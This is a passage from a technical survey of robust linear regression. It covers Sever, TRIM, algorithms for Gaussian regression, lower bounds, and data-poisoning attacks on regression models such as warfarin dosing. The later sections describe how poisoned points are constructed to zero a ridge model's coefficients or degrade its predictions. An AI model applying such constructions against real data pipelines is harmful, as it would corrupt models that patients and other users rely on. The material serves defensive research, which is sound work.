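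For general covariates, Prasad and colleagues prove an error bound of order σ√(ε log p) under Huber contamination, with a factor that depends on the covariance matrix. The contamination fraction ε must be below a constant divided by κ² log p, where κ is the condition number, so the method tolerates less contamination when the covariates vary much more in some directions than in others. The covariates also need bounded eighth moments. The proof uses a fresh batch of data at each step, though the experiments suggest this is unnecessary.

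Estimating the averages of xy and xxᵀ robustly just once, then solving for the coefficients, gives an error that grows with the size of β. This is because the average of xy is the negative of the gradient at b = 0, where the clean gradients have a variance of up to σ² + 2‖β‖². Repeated steps remove this dependence on β.

In their main simulation, 10% of the points had a response of zero and covariates with p times the clean standard deviation. The errors of least squares, Huber regression, TORRENT, RANSAC and the shortcut all grew with p, while the error of robust gradient descent did not. But a rule that deletes points with long covariate vectors would have caught these outliers, because with 100 covariates their vectors were about 100 times as long as the clean ones.

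A second experiment reconstructed photographs of faces from 20 standard components after ten square blocks had covered up to 28% of the pixels. Robust gradient descent had an average error of 0.09 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.175 for TORRENT and 0.21 for least squares. The lowest possible error with those components is 0.05. Only the responses are corrupt, as TORRENT assumes, but the contamination is far above the level its guarantee covers.

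### Sever line by line

Robust gradient descent has to process the whole data set at every step, and it forgets after each step which points looked bad. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, reverse the order. Their algorithm trains a model to completion by any ordinary method, filters the data once, and trains again. For linear regression it runs as follows:

1. Start with all n points.
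2. Fit b to the current points by least squares.
3. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each point at this b, and subtract the average gradient.
4. Put the centred gradients in a table with one row per point and one column per coefficient, and find the direction v in which the rows vary most.
5. Give each point the score τᵢ = (vᵀ(gᵢ − ḡ))², where ḡ is the average gradient.
6. If the average score is at most about 12σ², return b. Here σ² is an upper limit on the variance of the clean gradients.
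7. Otherwise, draw a random threshold between zero and the largest score, remove all points that reach it, and go back to step 2.

Step 6 compares the average of the scores with a multiple of σ², as the proof requires. The printed pseudocode instead compares their sum with a multiple of σ.

Only step 2 is specific to the model. For a support vector machine, which classifies points by a dividing plane, or for a neural network, one would substitute that model's usual training program and gradients. Each round adds one run of a standard routine for the top singular vector, v. Diakonikolas and colleagues also describe a version that filters at every gradient step, much like the method of Prasad and colleagues. This version needs weaker assumptions, because a different set of points may count as clean at each b. They prefer Sever in practice because a filtering step takes more computation than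 a gradient step, Sever usually needs only a few rounds, and users can keep their existing training software.

The filter works well at the end of training because all the current gradients then average to zero. Let g be the average clean gradient at the fitted b. If a share ε of the points is bad, their average gradient must be −g(1 − ε)/ε to cancel it. At ε = 1%, that is 99 times as long as g. The variance in the direction of g is then at least

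‖g‖²(1 − ε)/ε.

If no direction has a variance above 12σ², then ‖g‖ is at most σ√(12ε/(1 − ε)), or 0.35σ at ε = 1%. So either the outliers have little effect on the fit, or their gradients create a large variance in some direction. With standard normal covariates, ‖g‖ is also the distance from b to the true coefficients.

### The guarantee

Diakonikolas and colleagues state the theorem for general losses. It assumes strong contamination, and two conditions on the clean data. Some set of at least (1 − ε)n points must satisfy both of them for every permitted b:

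- *Bounded variance.* The gradients of these points have a variance of at most σ² in every direction.
- *Accurate average.* Their average gradient is within σ√ε of the average gradient of the clean population.

Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a b at which the gradient of the true expected loss has length at most of order σ√ε, plus the training program's convergence tolerance. The bound doesn't contain the number of coefficients p. It also holds for nonconvex losses, but for those a small gradient may occur at a poor local minimum or a saddle point. If the loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least some ξ > 0 in every direction, the excess loss is of order εσ²/ξ.

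The proof follows the two arguments given for the filter. In each round, Sever removes on average at least as many bad points as clean ones. The number of bad points remaining plus clean points removed therefore does not grow on average. It starts at no more than εn, so the probability that it ever exceeds 10εn is at most 1/10. If it never does, the small variance at the end bounds the true gradient, as in the calculation above. Every round except the last removes at least one point, so there are at most n rounds.

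For linear regression, the variance of the clean gradients grows as b moves away from the true coefficients, so no single σ works for every b. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore run Sever several times, each time restricting the search to a smaller region around the last answer. If the covariates have bounded fourth moments and comparable variance in every direction, and the noise is independent of them with variance 1, the error in the coefficients is of order √ε. If the covariates' variance instead ranges from γ to 1 across directions, the error bound grows in proportion to 1/γ.

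For small ε, Sever's guarantee is better than that of the 2018 sum-of-squares algorithm but worse than that of Bakshi and Prasad's version. Both of those algorithms need to solve a very large semidefinite program, which Sever avoids. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that robust estimates of the gradient lead to robust regression, though not necessarily with the optimal error.

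A weakness of the theory is how much data it requires. The regression theorem needs p⁵/ε² points, up to a constant. With ten covariates and ε = 1%, p⁵/ε² is already a billion. For support vector machines and logistic regression, about p/ε points are enough, up to logarithmic factors, but the bound on the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), which shrinks very slowly as ε decreases.

### Drug design and spam

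No realistic data set meets these requirements, so the case for Sever in practice rests on experiments. For these, Diakonikolas and colleagues simplified the algorithm. In each round they removed a fixed share of the points, those with the highest scores, instead of using a random threshold, and they ran a fixed number of rounds instead of using the stopping rule. They set the share according to the true ε, which a real defender would have to guess. For regression, they ran four rounds and removed a share of ε/2 in each, so at 10% contamination they discarded almost a fifth of the data, about twice the number of outliers. For classification, they centred the gradients and removed points separately within each class.

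They compared Sever with six alternatives. One leaves the data alone. Four others use the same rounds of training and removal but score the points differently:

- by the distance of the covariates from their mean
- by the loss
- by the length of the gradient
- by the distance of the gradient from the average gradient

The last of these differs from Sever only in measuring the distance over all directions together instead of along v. The sixth alternative was RANSAC, which had an unfair advantage because Diakonikolas and colleagues counted the lowest test error among all its random fits. A user could not identify the best fit without clean test data.

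The regression data come from a public database of drug-like compounds. The task is to use 410 covariates to predict a compound's activity against a protein. There are 3,084 compounds for training and 1,000 for testing, whereas the regression theorem would require about 10¹⁵ training points. The model is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

The attack aims to make the fitted coefficients zero, so that the model predicts the same value for every compound. The clean data consist of a table of covariates X and a vector of responses y. The attacker chooses two numbers, α and β′, and adds m points that all have covariates yᵀX/(αm) and response −β′. Ridge regression gives zero coefficients when the sum of xᵢyᵢ over all the points is zero. The clean points contribute yᵀX to this sum and the bad points contribute −(β′/α)yᵀX, so the two cancel if α = β′.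 A large α makes the bad points' covariates inconspicuous but their responses extreme, and a small α does the reverse. The attacker can choose a value in between at which neither stands out, and adds a little random noise so that the points are not identical.

| | Without outliers | Sever | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug design, 10% outliers (mean squared error) | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
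| Enron spam, 1% outliers (test emails misclassified) | 3% | 7.34% | 13.43% to 20.48% |

On the drug data, the outliers increased the error by 0.19 with Sever and by 0.28 with the best alternative, a modest difference. Sever had a clear advantage only above about 5.5% contamination. Most of the alternatives did worse than no defence, because they removed mainly clean points and so gave the outliers more weight. Histograms show that the alternative rules gave the outliers scores in the middle of the clean points' range, which is why they missed them, while along v the outliers' scores lay far out in the tail. Sever's error remained fairly small even when Diakonikolas and colleagues tuned the attack against it. At low contamination, every method had a lower error than ordinary training on the original data, apparently because the data already contained a few natural outliers.

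The spam data consist of 4,137 training emails and 1,035 test emails from the Enron corporation, with 5,116 covariates, and the model was a support vector machine. The attacks came from an existing method for poisoning training data while evading common outlier checks, run with 96 different settings. The table gives each method's error under the attack that raised it most. About 40 malicious emails were enough to raise the error from 3% to at least 13% with every alternative to Sever, and to more than double it with Sever.

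At 3% contamination, Sever's worst error was 13.53%. Diakonikolas and colleagues examined 48 attacks at this level and found that the error stayed below 7% for 42 of them but was much higher for the other six. This happened because the support vector machine's loss is exactly zero for points that the model classifies correctly by a sufficient margin, so those points have zero gradients and low scores. In the six attacks, one group of outliers shifted the model so far that a second group counted as correctly classified. Retraining exposed the second group once the filter had removed the first, but the experiment allowed only two rounds. With a third round, the error was at most 7.4% for all six attacks.

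This repair was made after the attacks had succeeded, and the attacks were not then adapted to it. The theoretical stopping rule would have kept filtering while the variance remained high, but it needs a value for σ², which has to come from clean data or a guess. It also assumes that the clean gradients have no direction of unusually large variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often have a few such directions, where the filter would remove genuine points, as it did with the four people from Turkey. Other researchers have since tested Sever against poisoning attacks designed for regression. Spectral defences for neural networks also look for outliers along the direction of largest variance.

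## How much data and computing time robust Gaussian regression needs

Sever's theorem for linear regression requires p⁵/ε² data points, or 10¹⁹ for p = 1,000 covariates and ε = 1%. Other algorithms need far less data, but their guarantees are hard to compare because the assumptions differ, so we will use a single problem. In this problem, the clean covariates are normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and the response is xᵀβ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The adversary may corrupt whole points, including the covariates. The error of an estimate b is its prediction error, the root-mean-square difference between xᵀb and xᵀβ for a clean x. If Σ is the identity matrix, this is the distance between b and β.

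Regression depth reaches the best possible error, of order σε, with about p/ε² points, but it takes exponential time. For p = 1,000 and ε = 1%, that is about ten million points for an error of about 0.01σ. These figures, like most of those below, ignore constants and logarithms, so they can be used to compare methods but not to plan a study. How close a practical algorithm can come to them depends mainly on whether the analyst knows Σ.

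### Known covariance

An analyst who knows Σ can multiply each covariate vector by Σ^(−1/2), which gives the clean covariates variance 1 in every direction. For this case, *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with error of order σε·log(1/ε). The algorithm needs about p/ε² points, the same as regression depth, and allows strong contamination.

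The product yx has mean β, so a robust mean of these products estimates the coefficients. For clean data, the covariance matrix of yx is (σ² + ‖β‖²)I + ββᵀ, and the filter can test the sample against this matrix. The error of a single estimate grows with ‖β‖. Subtracting the fitted values from y and repeating the estimate on fresh data removes this dependence from the error, but the amount of data needed then depends on ‖β‖.

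When the same data are reused, the error in the current fit can point towards one of the data points, a problem that recurs throughout this subject. Suppose p = 1,000, there are 100,000 clean points, and the error is a vector of length 1 pointing towards a data point x₁. Since x₁ has length about √1,000 ≈ 32, its residual is about 32 and its gradient (residual times covariates) has length about 1,000. The squared gradient is about a million, so this one clean point adds about 10 to an average that should be a small constant. Making such points harmless for every possible fit requires more than p² data points.

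Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid this by temporarily setting aside points with large residuals. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Fit b to the current points by least squares, and estimate the scale of the residuals from their interquartile range.
2. If the mean squared residual is larger than this scale allows, find a distance beyond which there are more residuals than a normal distribution would produce. Remove those points and return to step 1.
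3. Set aside all points whose residuals exceed 6√ln(1/ε) times the scale (12.9 times at ε = 1%), and average the gradients of the others. If the covariates vary too much in the direction of this average, remove the points that lie too far out along it and return to step 1.
4. Find the direction in which the gradients of the points not set aside vary most. If the variance is too large, remove the extreme points in that direction, put the points set aside back, and return to step 1.
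5. If no test has removed anything, return b.

Least squares makes the gradients of all the current points average to zero. The tests in steps 2 and 3 ensure that the points set aside contribute little to this average, and step 4 ensures that the average of the rest is close to its clean value, which is β − b up to sign. Together they give

‖b − β‖ ≤ q√(σ² + ‖b − β‖²),

where q is of order ε·log(1/ε). If q is below 1, solving for the error gives at most qσ/√(1 − q²), whatever the length of β.

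At ε = 1%, ε·log(1/ε) is 0.046, while the √ε in Sever's guarantee is 0.1. The improvement comes from assuming that the covariates are normal, which determines how many points should lie beyond any given distance.

The remaining factor of log(1/ε) disappears under Huber contamination. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that reaches an error of order σε with about p/ε² points. It runs in time of order np + 1/ε^(2+c), up to logarithmic factors, for any small constant c > 0, and the error bound grows in proportion to 1/c. For most realistic values of ε, the np term dominates, so the algorithm takes little more time than reading the data. It was the first polynomial-time algorithm to reach the optimal order of error for this problem.

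The method turns regression into mean estimation in a different way. It first uses an existing algorithm to get within order σε·log(1/ε) of β and subtracts that fit from the responses. The remaining coefficient vector, still written β, is short. Among clean points with a given response y, the covariates are normal with mean yβ/(σ² + ‖β‖²), and because β is short, their variance is nearly equal in every direction. Selecting clean points by y therefore gives a sample whose mean is proportional to β.

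The filter for this mean has to be stricter than the usual one. Bad points that shift the mean by s add about s²/ε to the variance in that direction, so limiting the shift to order ε requires reducing the excess variance to order ε. The usual filter can only reduce it to order ε·log(1/ε), because below that level it cannot distinguish the bad points from the tail of the normal distribution. Projecting the points onto about log(1/ε) perpendicular directions at once makes the bad ones easier to find, since the length of a clean point's projection onto many directions is more predictable than its position along one. A few directions may keep a larger variance, and the algorithm searches those separately and more thoroughly.

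The restriction to Huber contamination appears necessary. An adversary who can also remove good points can change the shape of the tail, and statistical query and low-degree lower bounds are evidence that polynomial-time algorithms for estimating the mean then have an error of at least order ε√log(1/ε). At ε = 1% the extra factor is only 2.1, so the practical loss is small.

### The cost of estimating the covariance

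Σ is unknown in most applications. Ordinary least squares does not need it, and with clean data about p points are enough to estimate Σ to within 10% in every direction. Contamination makes this estimate much harder. A robust estimate of the variance along v has to limit the influence of points with a large (vᵀx)², so the algorithm has to check how much these squares vary, which involves the fourth power of vᵀx. When v points towards a data point x₁, that point contributes about p² to the sum of fourth powers, as in the example above. The check therefore needs on the order of p² clean points to be reliable in every direction.

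Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart estimate Σ robustly from about p²/ε² extra points, then rescale the covariates and run the algorithm for known covariance. The extra points need no responses, which helps when covariates are easier to collect than responses. For example, a city may have the floor area and age of every house on file but sale prices for only a few. For p = 1,000 and ε = 1%, however, the method needs 10¹⁰ points, a thousand times as many as regression depth.

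A 2025 algorithm by Ilias Diakonikolas, Samuel Hopkins, Ankit Pensia and Stefan Tiegel needs less data when ε is small. According to Adil and colleagues, it estimates the covariance from about ε²p^(2+2δ) + p^(1+δ) points, for any constant δ > 0. With p = 1,000 and ε = 1%, ε²p² is 100, so the second term dominates and the sample needs to be little larger than p. The algorithm uses sum-of-squares certificates and runs in polynomial time, but not in near-linear time.

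### Where the condition number comes from

The fast algorithms do not estimate Σ, so their error depends on the condition number κ. A large κ is common even if every covariate has variance 1. If floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.9, their sum and difference, scaled to unit length, have variances of 1.9 and 0.1, so κ is 19.

To see how κ enters, scale the covariates so that the largest variance is 1 and the smallest is 1/κ. At coefficients b, the average clean gradient is

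Σ(b − β).

Robust gradient descent estimates this average with an error of order √ε(σ + ‖b − β‖), because the spread of the clean gradients grows with the distance from β. If b is wrong in the direction of least variance, the gradient has length only ‖b − β‖/κ, so the estimate is useful only if √ε is well below 1/κ, meaning that εκ² is small. Even then, progress stops once the error due to noise, √ε·σ, is as large as the gradient, which leaves the coefficients off by about σκ√ε. Since no direction has a variance above 1, the same quantity also bounds the prediction error.

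*Optimal Robust Linear Regression in Nearly Linear Time* (Cherapanamjeri, Aras and colleagues, 2020) follows this approach. Its algorithm needs only about p/ε points and has a running time of order npκ/ε⁶. This is nearly linear in the size of the data, but at ε = 1% the factor 1/ε⁶ is 10¹². Jambulapati and colleagues removed that factor in 2021 with a better mean estimator. They also used accelerated gradient descent, which carries momentum from one step to the next and so needs about √κ steps instead of κ. Their algorithm, RobustAccel, has a running time of about np√κ, with the same data requirement and error.

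The bound σκ√ε is pessimistic, because an error in a direction where the covariates hardly vary has little effect on predictions. Let Δ be the prediction error of b. For normal covariates, the spread of the clean gradients is at most of order σ + Δ, and Δ is at most √κ times the length of Σ(b − β). If an algorithm has filtered the points so that a least-squares fit leaves a clean gradient of order √ε(σ + Δ), it follows that

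Δ ≤ C√(εκ)(σ + Δ)

for some constant C. When εκ is small, the error is therefore of order σ√(εκ). A second algorithm by Jambulapati and colleagues, FastRegression, achieves this by alternating between least squares and filtering, as Sever does. Its proof builds on the argument that Bakshi and Prasad used for sums of squares.

For the two house covariates with κ = 19 and ε = 1%, εκ² is 3.6, so the theory of RobustAccel gives no guarantee. The value of εκ is 0.19, which may be small enough for FastRegression, depending on the constant. Its error would then be of order 0.44σ, almost ten times the 0.046σ of the method that estimates the covariance first.

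FastRegression also needed much more data, about p²/ε³ + p/ε⁴ points, and Jambulapati and colleagues asked whether the better error required this. In May 2026, Adil and colleagues showed that it does not when the covariates are normal, by proving that about p/ε⁴ points are enough for the same algorithm.

The earlier analysis required p² points because, as explained above, a clean point can be extreme in its own direction. For each direction u, the proof may ignore up to a share ε² of the clean points. Adil and colleagues ignore those with (uᵀx)² above 20/ε and show that the average of (uᵀx)²(vᵀx)² over the rest is bounded for every v. They split v into a part along u and a part perpendicular to u. For normal covariates, the projections onto these two parts are independent, so a large average is far less likely than the earlier, more general bound allowed. About p points are then enough to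 cover all directions at once, up to a factor that depends on ε. The 1/ε⁴ comes from checking that no direction has more than a share ε² of extreme points, since measuring a share to within ε² takes about 1/ε⁴ observations.

### The algorithms side by side

The table contains part of Adil and colleagues' comparison for unknown covariance and normal noise, with regression depth added. The last column gives the number of points for p = 1,000 and ε = 1%.

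| | Points | Running time | Error | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression depth | p/ε² | Exponential | σε | None | 10⁷ |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2018 | p²/ε² | Polynomial | σε·log(1/ε) | None | 10¹⁰ |
| Klivans and colleagues | p²/ε² | Polynomial | σ√ε | None | 10¹⁰ |
| Bakshi and Prasad | p²/ε² | Polynomial | σε^(3/4) | None | 10¹⁰ |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | p/ε | npκ/ε⁶ | σκ√ε | εκ² small | 10⁵ |
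| Jambulapati and colleagues, RobustAccel | p/ε | np√κ | σκ√ε | εκ² small | 10⁵ |
| Jambulapati and colleagues, FastRegression | p²/ε³ + p/ε⁴ | np√κ/ε | σ√(εκ) | εκ small | 10¹² |
| Adil and colleagues | p/ε⁴ | np√κ/ε | σ√(εκ) | εκ small | 10¹¹ |

"None" means no condition that involves κ. All the polynomial-time methods still require ε to be below some constant.

In the example, the 2026 analysis reduces FastRegression's data requirement tenfold, to 10¹¹ points. This is still ten times the requirement of the 2018 method, which also has a smaller error and does not depend on κ. The new bound, p/ε⁴, is lower than the older one, p²/ε², only when p exceeds 1/ε², which is 10,000 at ε = 1%. At ε = 10% the threshold is only 100 covariates, so for p = 1,000 the new bound is 10⁷ points and the older one is 10⁸. However, κ must then be well below 10.

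At eight bytes per number, 10¹¹ points with 1,000 covariates take up 800 terabytes, while the 10⁵ points that RobustAccel uses take up 0.8 gigabytes. If κ is close to 1, the two errors are of the same order, so RobustAccel is clearly the better choice in this example.

If κ is large and ε is small, another option is to use the 2025 covariance estimator first. Adil and colleagues describe estimating Σ from half the sample, rescaling the other half so that κ is close to 1, and then running a fast regression algorithm. With RobustAccel, this would take about 10⁵ points in the example and give an error of order 0.1σ for any κ, ignoring the factor p^δ. However, the covariance step would make the whole procedure slower. At this level of contamination, the dependence on κ thus comes from requiring near-linear time rather than from a shortage of data.

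### What the lower bounds prove

The 2023 algorithm reaches the optimal order of error in almost linear time under Huber contamination with known covariance. Diakonikolas and colleagues note in their 2026 paper on adaptive contamination that a gap between efficient and optimal methods appears in this model only when the covariance is unknown. The evidence for the gap is a set of lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms.

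A statistical query algorithm works with averages that are accurate only to within a tolerance τ. Since n points determine an average to within about 1/√n, a tolerance of τ corresponds to 1/τ² points. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018) prove that with fewer than about p² points in this sense, such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries to get an error well below order √ε. This holds for noise with σ at most 1 and for κ at most 2, even under Huber contamination.

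In the proof, the coefficient vector points in an unknown direction v, which the adversary tries to hide. Given the response y, the clean covariates are normal, with a mean shifted along v by about √ε·y. The adversary adds bad points so that, among all points with that y, the covariates have the same first three moments as standard normal ones. Hiding a shift of μ requires a fraction of about μ² bad points, which is of order ε when averaged over y. The bad points add variance along v, so the clean variance in that direction must be below 1 for the total to equal 1. An analyst who knew the clean covariance Σ would notice this lower variance, so the construction works only when the covariance is unknown.

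With three moments matched, only the fourth and higher moments along v can reveal the direction. Two random directions in p dimensions have an inner product of about 1/√p, and the similarity between the corresponding data distributions depends on the fourth power of that inner product, about 1/p². There are exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and any single query with a tolerance above about 1/p gives the same answer for almost all of them as it would if x and y were unrelated. Each query therefore rules out only a few directions. A tolerance of 1/p corresponds to p² data points.

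Adil and colleagues extend this to larger κ. If the clean variance along v is only 1/κ, the same shift of √ε·y requires a coefficient vector κ times as long, which changes predictions √κ times as much. When εκ is below a constant, an efficient statistical query algorithm therefore needs on the order of p²/(√κ·e^(O(1/ε))) points to get an error well below √(εκ), which matches the error of FastRegression. But at ε = 1%, e^(1/ε) is about 10⁴³, which makes the bound too small to matter. It is informative only when ε is at least about 1/log p, which is 14% for p = 1,000.

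They also use low-degree polynomials to study the case where εκ is not small, for which none of the near-linear algorithms has a guarantee. Suppose the data come either from a null distribution, in which x and y are unrelated, or from a contaminated regression. The advantage is the largest value, over all polynomials of the data of degree at most D, of the polynomial's mean under the regression divided by its root-mean-square value under the null distribution. A constant polynomial has a ratio of 1, so an advantage close to 1 means that no polynomial of degree at most D separates the two cases reliably. Many spectral methods amount to evaluating such polynomials.

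In the hard case, the clean covariates again have variance 1/κ along v, and the bad points cancel both the missing variance and the correlation between x and y. Because the bad points are few, their correlation with y has to be strong, and it can be strong enough only if εκ is at least 1 − ε. The condition on εκ in the fast algorithms thus reappears in the lower bound. Above this level, polynomials of degree up to a power of log n fail unless n is at least about

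min(pε²κ², p²ε²).

Adil and colleagues show that estimating the regression well would solve this test. So with fewer points, it may be hard to do much better than setting every coefficient to zero. For p = 1,000,000, ε = 10% and κ = 1,000, both terms are 10¹⁰, ten thousand times the number of covariates. The result assumes that ε is well above 1/√p, which is about 3% for p = 1,000, so it does not cover the worked example either. It also leaves a gap, because no known efficient algorithm needs only pε²κ² points when κ is below √p.

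Both kinds of bound hold for the algorithms they cover without assuming that P differs from NP or any other unproved conjecture about how long computations take. That the bounds extend to all polynomial-time algorithms is a conjecture. Samuel Hopkins proposed a version of it for low-degree polynomials in 2018, and Rares-Darius Buhai and three co-authors found a counterexample in 2025. Gaussian elimination lies outside both classes of algorithms, but it is unlikely to help here because it needs exact equations, which ordinary noise in the responses destroys. According to the 2018 paper, all the recent algorithms for robust estimation in high dimensions at the time could be written as statistical query algorithms.

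### Data from a single time series

All these results assume that the clean points are independent. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, drop that assumption for a linear dynamical system, whose state at each step is a matrix A times the previous state plus Gaussian noise. They observe one run of T steps in which a fraction ε of the recorded states are wrong. The system itself is undisturbed, unlike in the work of Kim and Lavaei, where attacks changed the system but the states were recorded correctly. Each wrong record corrupts two regression equations, because it is the response in one and the covariate in the next.

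Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi adapt least trimmed squares by keeping an equation only if both its states are kept, and alternate between choosing the states and refitting A. They prove an error bound for a different estimator, which gives each equation its own error vector and penalises the lengths of these vectors. For p state variables and a matrix with k nonzero entries, the total error in A is of order √(k/T) + √(pε), up to logarithms. The second term does not shrink as the record gets longer. For ten variables and ε = 1%, it is 0.32. The proof assumes that the system is stable and that the adversary chooses which times to corrupt without seeing the data, although the false values may depend on the correct part of the record.

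## TRIM and the poisoning of linear regression

Data poisoning is contamination by someone who wants a model trained on the data to make mistakes. It is a practical risk wherever many people contribute to a data set. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, give the example of a data set for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its 59 contributors each supplied 1.7% of the data on average, so one dishonest contributor could contaminate about 2% of it.

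The theorems about Sever and sums of squares cover every possible adversary, but only if the clean data meet certain conditions. Security researchers usually take real data instead, attack them as effectively as they can and measure the damage. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) carried out the first systematic study of this kind for linear regression and proposed a defence called TRIM.

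### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

An attacker may want to make all predictions worse (an availability attack) or to change a few chosen predictions and leave the others alone (an integrity attack). Jagielski and colleagues study availability attacks and measure success by the mean squared error on clean test data.

They consider two kinds of attacker. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the learning method and the fitted coefficients. A black-box attacker knows the method and the list of covariates, but has only a similar data set in place of the training data.

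The attacker has a budget of m bad points to add to n clean ones, so ε = m/(n + m). Unlike an adversary under strong contamination, the attacker cannot change or remove clean points. Each value in a bad point must also lie within the range of the clean data, which Jagielski and colleagues scale to between 0 and 1. This rules out a point like (100, 0) in the earlier example, where the clean covariates end at 5. They cap ε at 20%, because an attacker can rarely control more than a small share of the participants in a crowdsourcing project or the packets in a network.

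### Damage to predicted prices and doses

The study covers ordinary least squares, ridge regression, LASSO (least squares with a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients) and elastic net, which combines the ridge and LASSO penalties. The three data sets contain warfarin doses for 5,700 patients, interest rates on loans from the Lending Club platform, and the sale prices of 1,460 houses. Turning each category into a column of zeros and ones gave 167, 89 and 275 covariates, respectively. The researchers used 1,400 records from each set and trained on a third of them, or about 470 clean points.

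The attack multiplied the mean squared error by up to 155.7. It did less damage on the loan data, which a linear model fitted poorly even before the attack. Attackers with only a substitute data set generally did about as well as those who knew the real one. A second attack, which needs much less information about the model, was usually somewhat weaker, but it took a tenth of a second on the house data, while the first took five to seven minutes.

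The researchers converted the errors for warfarin into weekly doses. The table shows how much the predictions changed when 20% of the training data were poisoned.

| Share of patients | Change in predicted dose, LASSO | Change in predicted dose, ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | at least 37% | at least 32% |
| 75% | at least 93% | at least 88% |
| 50% | at least 139% | at least 151% |
| 10% | at least 359% | at least 460% |

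The paper's introduction describes the second row differently, saying that the doses of 75% of patients changed by an average of 93.49%. In the detailed results that number is a quartile, so it is the smallest change among those patients, and their average was higher. With 8% bad points, half of the predicted doses still changed by about 75% or more. No patient received these doses, but too much warfarin can cause bleeding and too little can allow clots to form.

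### The TRIM algorithm

TRIM assumes that the defender knows m, and therefore n. It runs as follows:

1. Choose n of the n + m points at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residuals of all the points under the current fit.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest residuals.
4. Refit the model to those points, including its usual penalty on the coefficients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the training loss stops falling.

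Steps 2 to 4 are the concentration step of least trimmed squares with a penalty added, so TRIM must stop for the same reason. In theory it could go through every subset, but in the experiments it needed a few dozen rounds at most.

FAST-LTS starts from many tiny subsets in the hope that one contains no bad points. TRIM starts from a single large subset, which nearly always has about the same proportion of bad points as the full data. It can therefore get stuck in the same way as TORRENT, which starts from all the points.

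Jagielski and colleagues also prove a bound, which applies to the exact minimiser of the trimmed loss. Let L be the training loss of the model fitted to the n clean points alone. Keeping exactly those points is one of the permitted choices, so the smallest trimmed loss is at most L. At most m of the n points kept are bad, which leaves at least n − m clean ones. Their squared residuals sum to at most nL, so their mean squared error is at most

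n/(n − m) · L = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) · L.

The factor is 1.33 at ε = 20%. Jagielski and colleagues quote 1.25, which corresponds to m = 0.2n, or ε = 16.7%. The proof makes no assumption about the distribution of the data.

However, the bound covers only the clean points that the minimiser keeps. In the earlier example, the covariate is zero at 950 of 1,000 clean points and ±4.47 at the other 50, with y = x throughout. If an attacker adds 50 points on the line y = −x, slopes of 1 and −1 both give a trimmed loss of zero, each by discarding 50 points. The theorem holds for the slope −1 because the error on the 950 zeros is zero, but the error on all the clean data is 4. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on the remaining clean points should be similar if the attacker's share is small. Klivans and colleagues needed hypercontractivity for this step, which fails here because the kept clean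 points contain no information about the slope.

The bound also says nothing about local minima, where TRIM may stop.

### TRIM against older defences

In the experiments, TRIM's error was within 1% of the unpoisoned model's for both ridge regression and LASSO. The next table gives the errors for ridge regression on the house data, as multiples of the unpoisoned model's error. RONI ("reject on negative impact"), a method from spam filtering, discards a training point if including it makes the model noticeably worse on a small validation sample.

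| Defence | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Huber regression | 198 |
| RONI | 71 |
| RANSAC | 4.7 |
| TRIM | about 1 |

In the best case, TRIM's error was 1,295 times lower than Huber regression's. The attack never raised the undefended error more than 155.7-fold, so Huber regression must in that case have been about eight times worse than no defence. The factor of 1,295 therefore reflects how badly Huber regression failed as well as how well TRIM worked.

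TRIM's results also benefited from the order of the rows. *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reports that the published code placed the bad points after the clean ones, and that TRIM began with the first n rows instead of a random subset. TRIM therefore started from exactly the clean data. The 2020 paper repeated the test with shuffled rows and poisoning of up to 20%. The table gives the change in average error compared with undefended ridge regression, for two versions of the attack.

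| Data | Covariates | TRIM | Huber regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | −38%, −70% | +100%, +47% |
| Simulated radio network | 111 | +32%, +7% | +29%, +7% |
| Loans | 88 | −2%, −1% | +22%, +24% |
| Simulated power grid | 12 | −7%, −1% | −7%, −2% |
| Computer hardware | 6 | −86%, −62% | −36%, −40% |

TRIM still helped on four of the five data sets, but it was no longer close to perfect, and it did harm on the radio data. The same paper proposes giving less weight to points whose neighbourhood has an unusual geometry. The version of this defence that needs no knowledge of the attack reduced the error by about two thirds on the house data and left it roughly unchanged on the radio data.

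### Why the Huber loss fails

The Huber loss limits the influence of points with large residuals. In these attacks, no poisoned point needs a very large residual, because many of them each shift the fit moderately in the same direction.

The location problem shows how inconspicuous such points can be. Suppose 20% of the observations are bad and all lie on the same side, and the clean ones are standard normal. With k = 1.345, Huber's estimate is off by 0.42 standard deviations. To have this effect, the bad observations need to be only 1.8 standard deviations from the true centre, and about 4% of the clean observations lie at least that far out on the same side. Moving the bad points further away would not increase the error, because each point's influence is capped, but the capped influences of one fifth of the data still add up to enough to shift the estimate.

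In regression, a group of ordinary-looking points can shift the fit towards themselves until they get full weight and clean points look like outliers, as the leverage point (100, 0) did alone.

The number of covariates matters too. With 275 covariates and about 470 clean points, many coefficients depend on only a few houses, which a few bad points can outweigh. This fits the retest, where Huber regression did harm on the three data sets with many covariates and helped on the two with few.

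Huber regression does much better when only the responses are wrong. Müller and colleagues tested an attack that gives the bad points realistic covariates but false responses. With 2% bad points in the warfarin data, the average absolute error of ridge regression rose from 8.49 to 10.99, and the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose (within 20% of the correct one) fell by 22%. Huber regression's error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46.

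### Telling TRIM the wrong fraction

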